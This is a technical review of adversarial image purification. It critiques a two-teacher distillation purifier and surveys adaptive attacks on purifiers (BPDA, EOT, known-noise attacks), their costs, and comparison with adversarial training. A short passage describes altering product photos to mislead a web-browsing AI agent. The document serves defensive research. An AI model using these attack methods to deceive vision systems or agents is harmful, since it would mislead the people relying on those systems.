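The adversarially trained teacher takes in an image and returns an image, unlike the teachers in the section on distillation, which are robust classifiers. It can therefore teach a purifier to clean images, but it can't provide soft labels.

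All three networks are convolutional autoencoders of the same design. Fifteen blocks of layers compress the image and fifteen more rebuild it, with extra connections between the two halves, as in a U-Net. These connections may also carry some of the perturbation, which is why Naseer and colleagues left out a direct connection from input to output in NRP.

### The two teachers

Call the adversarially trained teacher A, the clean-image teacher N and the purifier P. A receives an image x′ that PGD has attacked with a budget of 8/255, and learns with the loss

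loss_A = MSE( A(x′), x ) − ln σ( p − q )

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of two images. The classifier outputs p for the restored image and q for the attacked one, and σ maps their difference to the range from 0 to 1. The second term has nearly the same form as the critic term in NRP, with the classifier in place of the critic and the attacked image in place of the clean one.

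Koo and colleagues do not specify which of a classifier's ten scores p and q are. The formula makes most sense if both are the score for the correct label. They write that training should maximise both outputs, but the formula rewards only a large difference between them, and q does not depend on the teacher's weights.

This term can be almost zero while the classifier is still wrong. Suppose the attack has lowered the correct label's score to −4 and the teacher brings it back to 0. The term is then only 0.018, but if "ship" has a score of 3, the classifier still predicts "ship". Cross-entropy on the restored image would not have this weakness.

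N sees only clean images and learns to reproduce them:

loss_N = MSE( N(x), x )

A network that simply copied its input would have a loss of zero.

Koo and colleagues intend A to teach the purifier to remove noise, and N to teach it to restore the features of the original image.

### Training the purifier

The purifier's loss gives equal weight to the original image and the teachers:

loss_P = 0.5 · MSE( P(x′), x ) + 0.5 · L_kd

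L_kd = ½ · Σ over both teachers of [ KL( g(T), g(P(x′)) ) + MSE( T, P(x′) ) ]

T is the image that a teacher returns, and g is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Koo and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for simplicity.

A photograph of a bird goes through the following steps:

1. PGD alters the photograph until the classifier mislabels it.
2. A restores the attacked photograph, and N reproduces the clean one.
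3. The purifier cleans the attacked photograph. Training compares the result with the original and with both teachers' images, then updates only the purifier's weights.
4. After training, both teachers are no longer needed. The purifier cleans new images, and the ResNet-56 labels them.

Step 2 follows the paper's text and diagram, but in the printed equation for L_kd, both teachers receive the attacked image. This matters because N has learned to copy its input. The table tracks one colour value, in units of 1/255, assuming that N copies perfectly. The last row gives the value that minimises the squared errors, which is the average of the three targets, weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

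| | N receives the clean image | N receives the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 100 |
| Attacked value | 108 | 108 |
| A's output | 102 | 102 |
| N's output | 100 | 108 |
| Best value for the purifier | 100.5 | 102.5 |

If N receives the attacked image, it teaches the purifier to keep part of the perturbation. If it receives the clean image, its output nearly matches the original, which the purifier's loss already contains. In both cases the purifier learns little of use from N, unless N's imperfect copies happen to help.

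The KL term probably also adds little. Its softmax is applied to pixel values rather than to a classifier's class scores. If the softmax runs over the whole image, the divergence between two similar images is about half the variance of their pixel differences, weighted toward brighter values, so it mostly repeats the squared error.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Koo and colleagues trained the teachers for 100 epochs and the purifier for 40. They compared the purifier with NRP and with SOAP, which Shi, Holtz and Mishne described in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). SOAP trains a classifier together with a second task that needs no labels, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. At test time, it alters the image in five small steps to improve performance on the second task.

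The table gives the ResNet-56's accuracy after purification. BIM is closely related to PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes a mistake.

| Test images | Koo and colleagues | NRP | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.46% | 89.46% | 89.46% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 40.20% | 35.07% | 39.14% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 33.57% | 35.57% | 35.65% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 40.12% | 39.79% | 37.43% |
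| BIM, 8/255 | 38.37% | 31.96% | 40.18% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.87% | 57.24% | 79.22% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 46.91% | 12.34% | 41.03% |

The new purifier did best against three of the six attacks and worst against two. It beat SOAP by 1.06 points under PGD at 8/255. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about one point from sampling alone, and Koo and colleagues report no repeated runs.

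The baselines are also uncertain. Naseer and colleagues trained NRP on 128-by-128-pixel crops of photographs, and Koo and colleagues do not mention retraining it for CIFAR-10's much smaller images. The SOAP column closely resembles results that Shi and colleagues published for the rotation version on a ResNet-18, which were 39.40% under PGD, 37.60% under FGSM and 79.80% under Carlini-Wagner. Those were "oracle" results, in which the experimenters chose the best purification strength for each image after the fact. The match may be a coincidence. Another version of SOAP, which compares the network's outputs for two altered copies of an image, reached 51.42% under PGD without an oracle, so Koo and colleagues probably did not compare their purifier with the best version.

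### Attacks that ignore the purifier

Koo and colleagues claim robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks. But they describe attacking all the test images first and then feeding the results to the purifier, with no attack computed through the purifier itself. This is an oblivious attack, like the original ones on HGD. Li, Xiao and colleagues noted in 2019 that many papers report results against oblivious attacks as white-box results.

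The AutoAttack result supports this reading. AutoAttack is a stronger test than 20 steps of PGD, so if it had attacked the purifier and classifier together, accuracy should have been no higher than under PGD at the same budget, but it was 6.7 points higher. Most likely, every attack targeted the ResNet-56 alone. Nearly all the attacked images would then fool the classifier without purification, and the table would show how well the purifier removes each attack's perturbations.

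Koo and colleagues also give a puzzling description of BIM, in which the attack always computes its gradient at the original image. Twenty steps of 2/255 in that fixed direction, clipped to a budget of 8/255, would produce the same image as FGSM, yet each of the three purifiers has a different accuracy under BIM than under FGSM. Either the description is wrong or the attack exceeded its stated budget.

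Li, Xiao and colleagues measured how much an oblivious attack can overstate robustness. Their purifier, which they trained adversarially without a teacher, had 62.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when PGD attacked only the classifier and 43.6% when it also attacked the purifier. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, including the purifier lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 0.2%. The 56.87% in the table above is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the purifier.

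Both purifiers protected classifiers with about 89% clean accuracy, but under oblivious PGD the one without a teacher did better by more than 22 points. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and attack details differ, so it does not prove that teachers do harm. Still, it makes the 40.20% look weak for such an easy test.

### The missing clean accuracy

All three entries in the "original" row are 89.46%, although three different purifiers would be unlikely to leave exactly the same number of images correctly classified. The ResNet-56 has the same accuracy without any purifier, so Koo and colleagues probably measured all three entries without one. If so, they have no evidence for their statement that the purifier prevents a loss of accuracy on original images.

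SOAP does lower clean accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, an undefended ResNet-18 had 90.54% clean accuracy, which fell to 71.97% with the rotation version of SOAP and to 84.07% with the version that compares two copies.

Koo and colleagues' purifier could lower clean accuracy a great deal, judging by its 56.87% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack. This attack changes images so little that a purifier's accuracy on them may be close to its accuracy on clean images. The purifier of Li, Xiao and colleagues reached 62.7% on the attacked images and 63.5% on clean ones, and the rotation version of SOAP reached 68.22% and 71.97%. But this is only a guess, because accuracy would also be low if Koo and colleagues' purifier left most of the perturbation in place.

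### What the ablation can show

Koo and colleagues also trained versions of the purifier with one teacher or none.

| Training | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no distillation | 34.16% | 28.01% | 38.07% | 33.29% | 56.54% | 43.20% |
| Teacher A only | 35.46% | 28.70% | 38.42% | 34.92% | 56.32% | 42.77% |
| Teacher N only | 35.77% | 29.47% | 36.93% | 34.88% | 57.90% | 40.50% |
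| Both teachers | 40.20% | 33.57% | 40.12% | 38.37% | 56.87% | 46.91% |

Under PGD at 8/255, either teacher alone added less than two points, while both together added six. On its own, the adversarially trained teacher (A) was no better than the one trained without attacks (N). If adversarial training had made A a better teacher, one would expect it to outperform N, at least under PGD.

Two teachers could have done better simply because of how the errors were weighted. If N's output is nearly the original image, adding N as a teacher only gives more weight to the original. A's share of the weight among the squared errors would then be 50% when A is the only teacher, 25% with both, and zero when N is the only teacher. The purifier with the 25% share did best. A purifier taught by A alone, with half the usual weight on the teacher, might have done just as well, but Koo and colleagues did not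 try this.

Averaging two teachers may also help regardless of what they have learned. Maroto and colleagues found ensembles of teachers useful for robust classifiers. Using two copies of N, trained from different random starting points, as the teachers would have tested this. Each version was run only once, so chance may also have contributed.

### Why use a teacher at all

The alternative to using a teacher is to train the purifier itself adversarially, with attacks that pass through both the purifier and the classifier. The main argument for a teacher is that this can take too much computation. Lin, Li and colleagues reported that generating 1,000 purified images and fine-tuning the purifier on them took 62 seconds with a GAN-based model but 144 minutes with a diffusion model. At those speeds, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 52 minutes with the GAN-based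 model and five days with the diffusion model. If a small network could be trained adversarially instead and then teach the large purifier, most of that computation would be unnecessary.

This argument does not apply to Koo and colleagues' purifier, which has the same design as its teachers. Training two teachers and a student takes more computation than training one purifier on the same attacked images.

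A teacher's soft labels can also give a classifier a better target than the data do. But a purifier's training data already include the original image, with 3,072 exact values, and an image-to-image teacher can only offer an imperfect copy. The copy might still be easier to learn from, because it leaves out details that the attack has made impossible to recover, but nobody seems to have tested this.

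A robust classifier would be a more promising teacher. A classifier's inner features show which details affect the label, while pixel differences do not, as HGD's experiments made clear. An adversarially trained classifier might teach the purifier to focus on details that are hard to fake. The purifier could then protect several standard classifiers and perhaps preserve more of their clean accuracy than replacing them with robust ones would.

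Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, came close to testing this. They trained a purifier, JATP, in front of a frozen classifier made robust with TRADES, using attacks computed through both networks. They then put the purifier in front of a different ResNet-18, trained with PGD. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under PGD attacks on the purifier and classifier together.

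| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% |

HGD and NRP, which learned only from attacks on other networks, made the robust classifier far easier to fool. JATP avoided nearly all of this damage but did not improve robustness. Every classifier in these tests was already robust, so the results do not show whether JATP could protect a standard one. They also do not show whether the guide's robustness mattered, because JATP never had a standard classifier as its guide.

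The strongest objection to using a teacher is that a purifier, like a student classifier, can match the teacher on the training images without becoming robust. Finding the purifier's own weaknesses requires running attacks through it during training, which takes the computation that the teacher was supposed to save.

### Lessons from classifier teachers

In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, a student classifier kept much more of a large teacher's robustness when training included attacks on the student itself. A purifier probably also needs training that includes attacks on the purifier itself, for the reason just given.

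The teacher's robustness also seems to matter. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses an adversarially trained teacher to improve students with provable robustness. With a standard teacher instead, the student's certified accuracy fell below that of the same method without distillation. At a budget of 2/255, taking the teacher's features from clean images also worked better than taking them from attacked ones. This suggests giving a purifier's teacher the original photograph and training the purifier to match the resulting features.

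A purifier should perhaps not follow its teacher on every image. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021), which introduced IAD, points out that even a robust teacher gives wrong answers on some training images. A purifier's training could ignore the teacher whenever the classifier mislabels the image that the teacher returns.

Other lessons depend on the type of teacher. Lee and Chung compared 15 robust teachers and found that some produced students with robust accuracy well below that of TRADES without a teacher, while others produced students well above it. Their 2026 paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, proposes choosing a teacher by the entropy of its class probabilities. An image-to-image network doesn't output class probabilities, so this rule could apply only to a classifier teacher. The conflict between standard and robust teachers may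 also be weaker in Koo and colleagues' method, because A and N both have the same original image as their target.

### Later purifiers

No purifier published since 2023 appears to have learned from an adversarially trained teacher, so the direct evidence for this approach is one small study on one dataset with one classifier. Most later work uses diffusion models, which *NADD* (2026) calls the state of the art for purification. Huang and colleagues use distillation to reduce the number of denoising steps in their purifier, not to copy a robust network. Tang and Zhang's adversarially trained network cleans its own input and does not teach a student network. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lowers an image's expected reconstruction error under noise, also without a robust teacher.

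The most closely related work is *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which trains a classifier to label clean images correctly and to give similar scores to clean and attacked versions of the same image, much as TRADES does. The attacks used in training do not pass through the diffusion model, which keeps the compute manageable. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradients steer the image towards a label and towards scores like those of the attacked input. A robust classifier should guide this process more reliably, because an attack changes its scores less.

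This classifier guides the purifier without changing the diffusion model's weights. It has to run during purification, at each of the 70 denoising steps in the main tests. If a student model could learn to produce the guided result directly, the classifier would no longer be needed at test time.

### An experiment to measure the teacher's value

A fair test would train several purifiers that differ only in their teacher. Let F be a frozen standard classifier and h the features that a frozen teacher computes. Each purifier would minimise

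CE( F(P(x + δ)), y ) + MSE( P(x), x ) + λ · MSE( h(P(x + δ)), h(x) )

PGD would choose a new δ at every update by attacking the purifier and F as a single network. The first two terms are close to Li, Xiao and colleagues' method, and the third adds the teacher.

| Version | Teacher | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (λ = 0) | Shows what adversarial training of the purifier achieves alone |
| 2 | Standard classifier | Shows the effect of matching any classifier's features |
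| 3 | Adversarially trained classifier | Shows the effect of the teacher's robustness |
| 4 | Image-to-image teacher A | Tests Koo and colleagues' idea, with A's restored image as the target |

The teachers in versions 2 and 3 should have the same design and training images, so that they differ only in adversarial training. A copy of F would not work as the standard teacher, because the purifier already receives F's gradient through the first term. Version 4 also needs a control, an image-to-image teacher trained without attacked images.

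Each version should run with several values of λ and at least five random starting points. The tests should cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and apply the purifier to clean images as well as attacked ones. The attacks should be computed through the whole system, including the purifier. Testing the purifier with a second standard classifier that was not used in training would show whether it can be reused.

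The teacher's robustness is valuable if version 3 has higher robust accuracy than version 2 at the same clean accuracy, by more than the variation between runs. The teacher is worth training only if version 3 also beats version 1 when version 1 can use the computation spent on training the teacher. The results should include the teacher's own clean and robust accuracy, because anyone with only one classifier to protect could replace it with the teacher.

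A university laboratory could run this experiment. Adversarial training of a MobileNetV2 took Goldblum and colleagues 41 hours. If each run took as long, training each of the four versions five times at one value of λ would take about 34 days on one graphics card, or just over four days on eight.

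## Purifiers against attackers who know about them

Koo and colleagues' two-teacher purifier has been tested only against attacks on the classifier behind it. When evaluators attack a purifier and its classifier together, most of the reported robustness usually disappears. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through HGD and its classifier on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in HGD's own tests, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack always produced the wrong label the attackers had chosen. Accuracy also fell to 0% for Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image.

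HGD was easy to test because it is a fixed, differentiable network. Other purifiers contain steps with no usable derivative, or add fresh random noise to every image. Diffusion purifiers run a large network so many times that computing an exact gradient can take more memory than a graphics card has. Evaluators have ways around all these difficulties, but each can make a purifier look more robust than it is.

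### A stand-in for the purifier's gradient

For a purifier P in front of a classifier F, the gradient that PGD follows is

∇ₓ J(F(P(x)), y) = Dᵀg

where g is the gradient of the loss at the purified image and D is the matrix of the purifier's derivatives. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), described in the first section, replaces D with the derivatives of a smooth stand-in. The usual stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged, which leaves the attacker with g alone.

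BPDA's identity approximation works well if the purifier barely changes the image, but it can fail if the purifier mixes pixel values. Suppose a purifier replaces each of two values with their average, and the correct label's score is 3z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the purified values. An attacker using BPDA lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε. The average stays the same, so the score does not change. An attacker using the true gradient would lower both inputs by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε.

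Diffusion purifiers change images a great deal. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and that purification increased this to 3.64. BPDA is therefore a poor test of such purifiers. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared it with attacks that compute gradients through the purifier, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. GDMP is another diffusion purifier, ADP uses a closely related model, and DISCO does not use diffusion.

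| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

Where the full gradient needed too much memory, Lee and Kim computed it through a process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. DiffPure's original evaluation had instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a differential equation for the gradient. The accuracy of that gradient depends on the numerical solver, and when Lee and Kim used the adjoint method in their own attack, DiffPure appeared to keep 74.38% robust accuracy.

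### Averaging over the randomness

Against a purifier that adds random noise, attackers average K gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ J(F(P(x; ωₖ)), y)

where ωₖ is the k-th draw of the noise. If K is too small, the attack follows a mostly random direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured 69.04% accuracy for DiffPure under 20 steps of PGD with one draw per step, and 55.96% with ten draws. With 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy was 48.93%.

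That last attack computes 4,000 gradients for every image. A similar test of 1,024 ImageNet images took about seven days on eight graphics cards. Evaluators with less computing power will tend to report higher robustness.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found a flaw in AutoAttack's version for random defences. It accepts a perturbed image as adversarial if the defence misclassifies it once, but that may be due to an unlucky draw of noise, and the same image often fails to fool the defence on the next draw. They changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's measured accuracy then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%.

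### Nine defences retested

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defences that adjust the input or the network while classifying an image. Five used a classifier that was already robust, so each of these defences can be compared directly with its classifier alone. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone | Time per image, relative to the classifier |
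|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, which adds a layer based on a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Anti-Adv, which moves inputs away from the decision boundary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Input adjustment with added noise (Wu, 2021) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Input adjustment with outside images (Mao, 2021) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

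Four of these defences made the classifier less robust, and Anti-Adv made no difference. The other four protected classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. Only ADP added much robustness, reaching 33.7% rather than the reported 69.71%. SOAP, one of the two purifiers that Koo and colleagues used for comparison, fell from 51.02% to 3.7% and took 518 times as long as its classifier.

SODEF's reported gain came from a mistake in testing. The original evaluation ran AutoAttack on the underlying TRADES classifier and passed the resulting images to SODEF. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to find an adversarial example, so many of these images were unaltered. In the retest, SODEF scored 60.9% on images made this way. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues used images perturbed by PGD instead, it scored 52.2%.

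### Is it fair to fix the noise?

DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in its original evaluation. Lee and Kim later estimated 46.84%, and Liu and Wei cite an estimate of 45.83% by Li and colleagues. Liu and Wei list 16.8% as the next result, but that figure is for a simpler diffusion purifier with a smaller network, tested against an attacker who knows the noise in advance.

Liu, Liu and colleagues obtained it by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would use. Their purifier adds noise to the image at the start and again during denoising.

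| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

In a similar experiment, Liu and Wei measured 59.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 23.7% under PGD when the attacker knew the purifier's noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 59.0% under BPDA with EOT to 29.5% under BPDA with known noise.

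Under the usual rules, a defender may keep random numbers secret if they are new for each input. The lower figures therefore describe an attacker with an unusual advantage, such as a leaked random seed. Liu, Liu and colleagues also argue that secret noise gives real protection. When they averaged the attack over 128 known draws, the perturbation raised the loss much less than one designed for a single draw, which suggests that no single perturbation works well against all the draws.

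Liu and Wei regard most of this protection as gradient masking. EOT optimises a perturbation for the average over many draws, but the defence uses a single draw, so they consider EOT a kind of transfer attack. The perturbations it found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best ones for the draw actually used.

That low correlation shows how much an attacker would gain by knowing the noise, not that a better attack exists without that knowledge. Gradient masking normally hides adversarial examples that an attacker could use, but if every draw of noise has a different weakness, there may be no perturbation that reliably beats a purifier with fresh noise. The higher figures apply to an attacker with one attempt and no knowledge of the noise, although stronger attacks may still lower them.

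But many attackers get more than one attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a random defence classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.9, this is 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after 50. A defence with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker. However, an attacker who learns the fixed noise can design a perturbation for it.

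Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible. Fixing DiffPure's noise lowered its accuracy only from 88% to 67%, so they concluded that most of its robustness came from the denoising. But they used AutoAttack's version of PGD, and the results of 16.8% and 23.7% for similar purifiers suggest that this attack was too weak.

A defender could also purify each image many times and take a majority vote. This makes lucky draws rarer, but it multiplies the computation and brings the deployed system closer to the average that an EOT attack targets.

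### What purification itself contributes

The robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise comes from purification itself. Liu and Wei took perturbed copies of an image within an ℓ2 radius of about 1.00 and purified them all with the same noise. The purified copies lay within a radius of 0.24, although their centre had moved away from the original image. A smaller group of images is less likely to cross the classifier's decision boundary. Adding more noise shrank the group further, and accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise rose from 0.1% after 10 noising steps to 8.6% after 50 and 35.3% after 150.

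Adversarial training can strengthen this part of the defence. In Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, a frozen standard classifier guides the search for perturbations that cause mistakes after denoising. ADDT reshapes these perturbations to resemble the random noise that a diffusion model normally removes, then trains the model to remove them. It raised DiffPure's accuracy under the 200-step attack from 48.93% to 55.76%, and also helped a simpler purifier when the attacker knew the noise.

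ADDT took 12 hours on four older graphics cards. One trained purifier can protect several classifiers. With the simpler purifier, four classifiers that had not guided the training kept between 46.09% and 52.54% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.46% for the classifier that had guided it.

### Image compression, shared weaknesses and web agents

Compressing an image and reconstructing it can remove some of a perturbation. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ImageNet with several attacks, including a form of BPDA in which a small network is trained to imitate the compressor. A ResNet-50 behind ordinary JPEG compression had 5.19% accuracy at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255.

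Compressors that fill in realistic detail did better. One of them, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, and raising it increased accuracy from 16.30% to 34.50% at 4/255 and from 8.60% to 21.18% at 8/255. These compressors add no random noise, so the dispute above does not apply to them. But the attacks normally used only ten steps, and longer ones might lower these figures.

Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and tried the resulting images on eight others, ranging from simple blurring to full diffusion purifiers. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without access to the target purifiers. All the purifiers protected the same standard ResNet-50, which the attacker knew, and this probably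 made transfer easier. Still, the result suggests switching at random between purifiers would give little protection.

In November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers for an AI agent that reads web pages as images (*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*). The agent had to choose a requested product from five on a shop page, while the attacker altered the photo of one of the other four. The attack budget of 64/255 made the changes visible but left the products recognisable to people. A fast version of Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier, kept 87.5% accuracy against attackers who did not know about it and 57.5% against those who did. With JPEG compression as the purifier, the corresponding accuracies were 40.0% and 8.3%.

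A version of Divide-and-Conquer that adds more noise kept 80.8% against informed attackers. These attackers averaged over only two draws of noise per step, and the test used 60 pages, so the results for both versions are probably too optimistic.

### Clean accuracy behind a purifier

Liu, Liu and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy a WideResNet-28-10 loses with each of two diffusion purifiers. The "random" one adds noise throughout denoising, while the "deterministic" one adds it only at the start.

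| Dataset | No purifier | Random denoising | Deterministic denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.12% | 85.94% | 88.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.66% | 57.52% | 63.28% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.37% | 57.13% | 60.35% |

The losses of 19.1 and 13.4 points on CIFAR-100 are about as large as those from adversarial training. The amount of noise controls a trade-off much like the one β controls in TRADES. Lee and Kim found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise. When Liu, Liu and colleagues added an extra random step to DiffPure's denoising, robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77% and clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%.

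Tests on standard images may underestimate the loss. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, point out that classifiers usually train on images with altered colours, while diffusion models usually don't. A diffusion purifier may therefore shift an unusually coloured photograph towards the colours it has learned, and the classifier may mislabel a picture it would otherwise have recognised.

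Fine detail can be lost. Lin, Guo and colleagues also tested the agent on questions about text in photographs. Shrinking each photograph to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels before purification lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying it in overlapping tiles at full resolution, with a majority vote over 20 draws, lowered accuracy by 4.0 points.

### Purifier or adversarially trained classifier?

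The next table compares WideResNet-28-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The results for adversarial training come from AutoAttack, and those for DiffPure come from PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws of secret noise. The attacks differ because AutoAttack is unreliable against randomised defences, but each is a strong test of the defence it is used on.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
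|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no extra images | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 48.93% |
| DiffPure with ADDT | 89.94% | 55.76% |

DiffPure is roughly level with plain PGD training, given that its robust accuracy was measured on 1,024 images and has a margin of error of about three points. ADDT does better than PGD training on both measures, provided the attacker has one attempt and does not know the noise. Adversarial training with images generated by a diffusion model is well ahead of both purifiers, so on this evidence a diffusion model is more useful for making training data than for cleaning inputs.

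*NADD* reports 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training. The best adversarially trained transformer reaches 71.0% at the same budget, so 44.23% is not a record for adversarial training. NADD's score was measured with AutoAttack and may be too high as a result.

In use, an adversarially trained classifier is as fast as any other network of its size, while a purifier adds time to every image. On one Nvidia H100 processor, *NADD* takes 1.08 seconds to purify an ImageNet image and DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds. Purifying a million images would therefore take 12.5 days with NADD and about 48 days with DiffPure.
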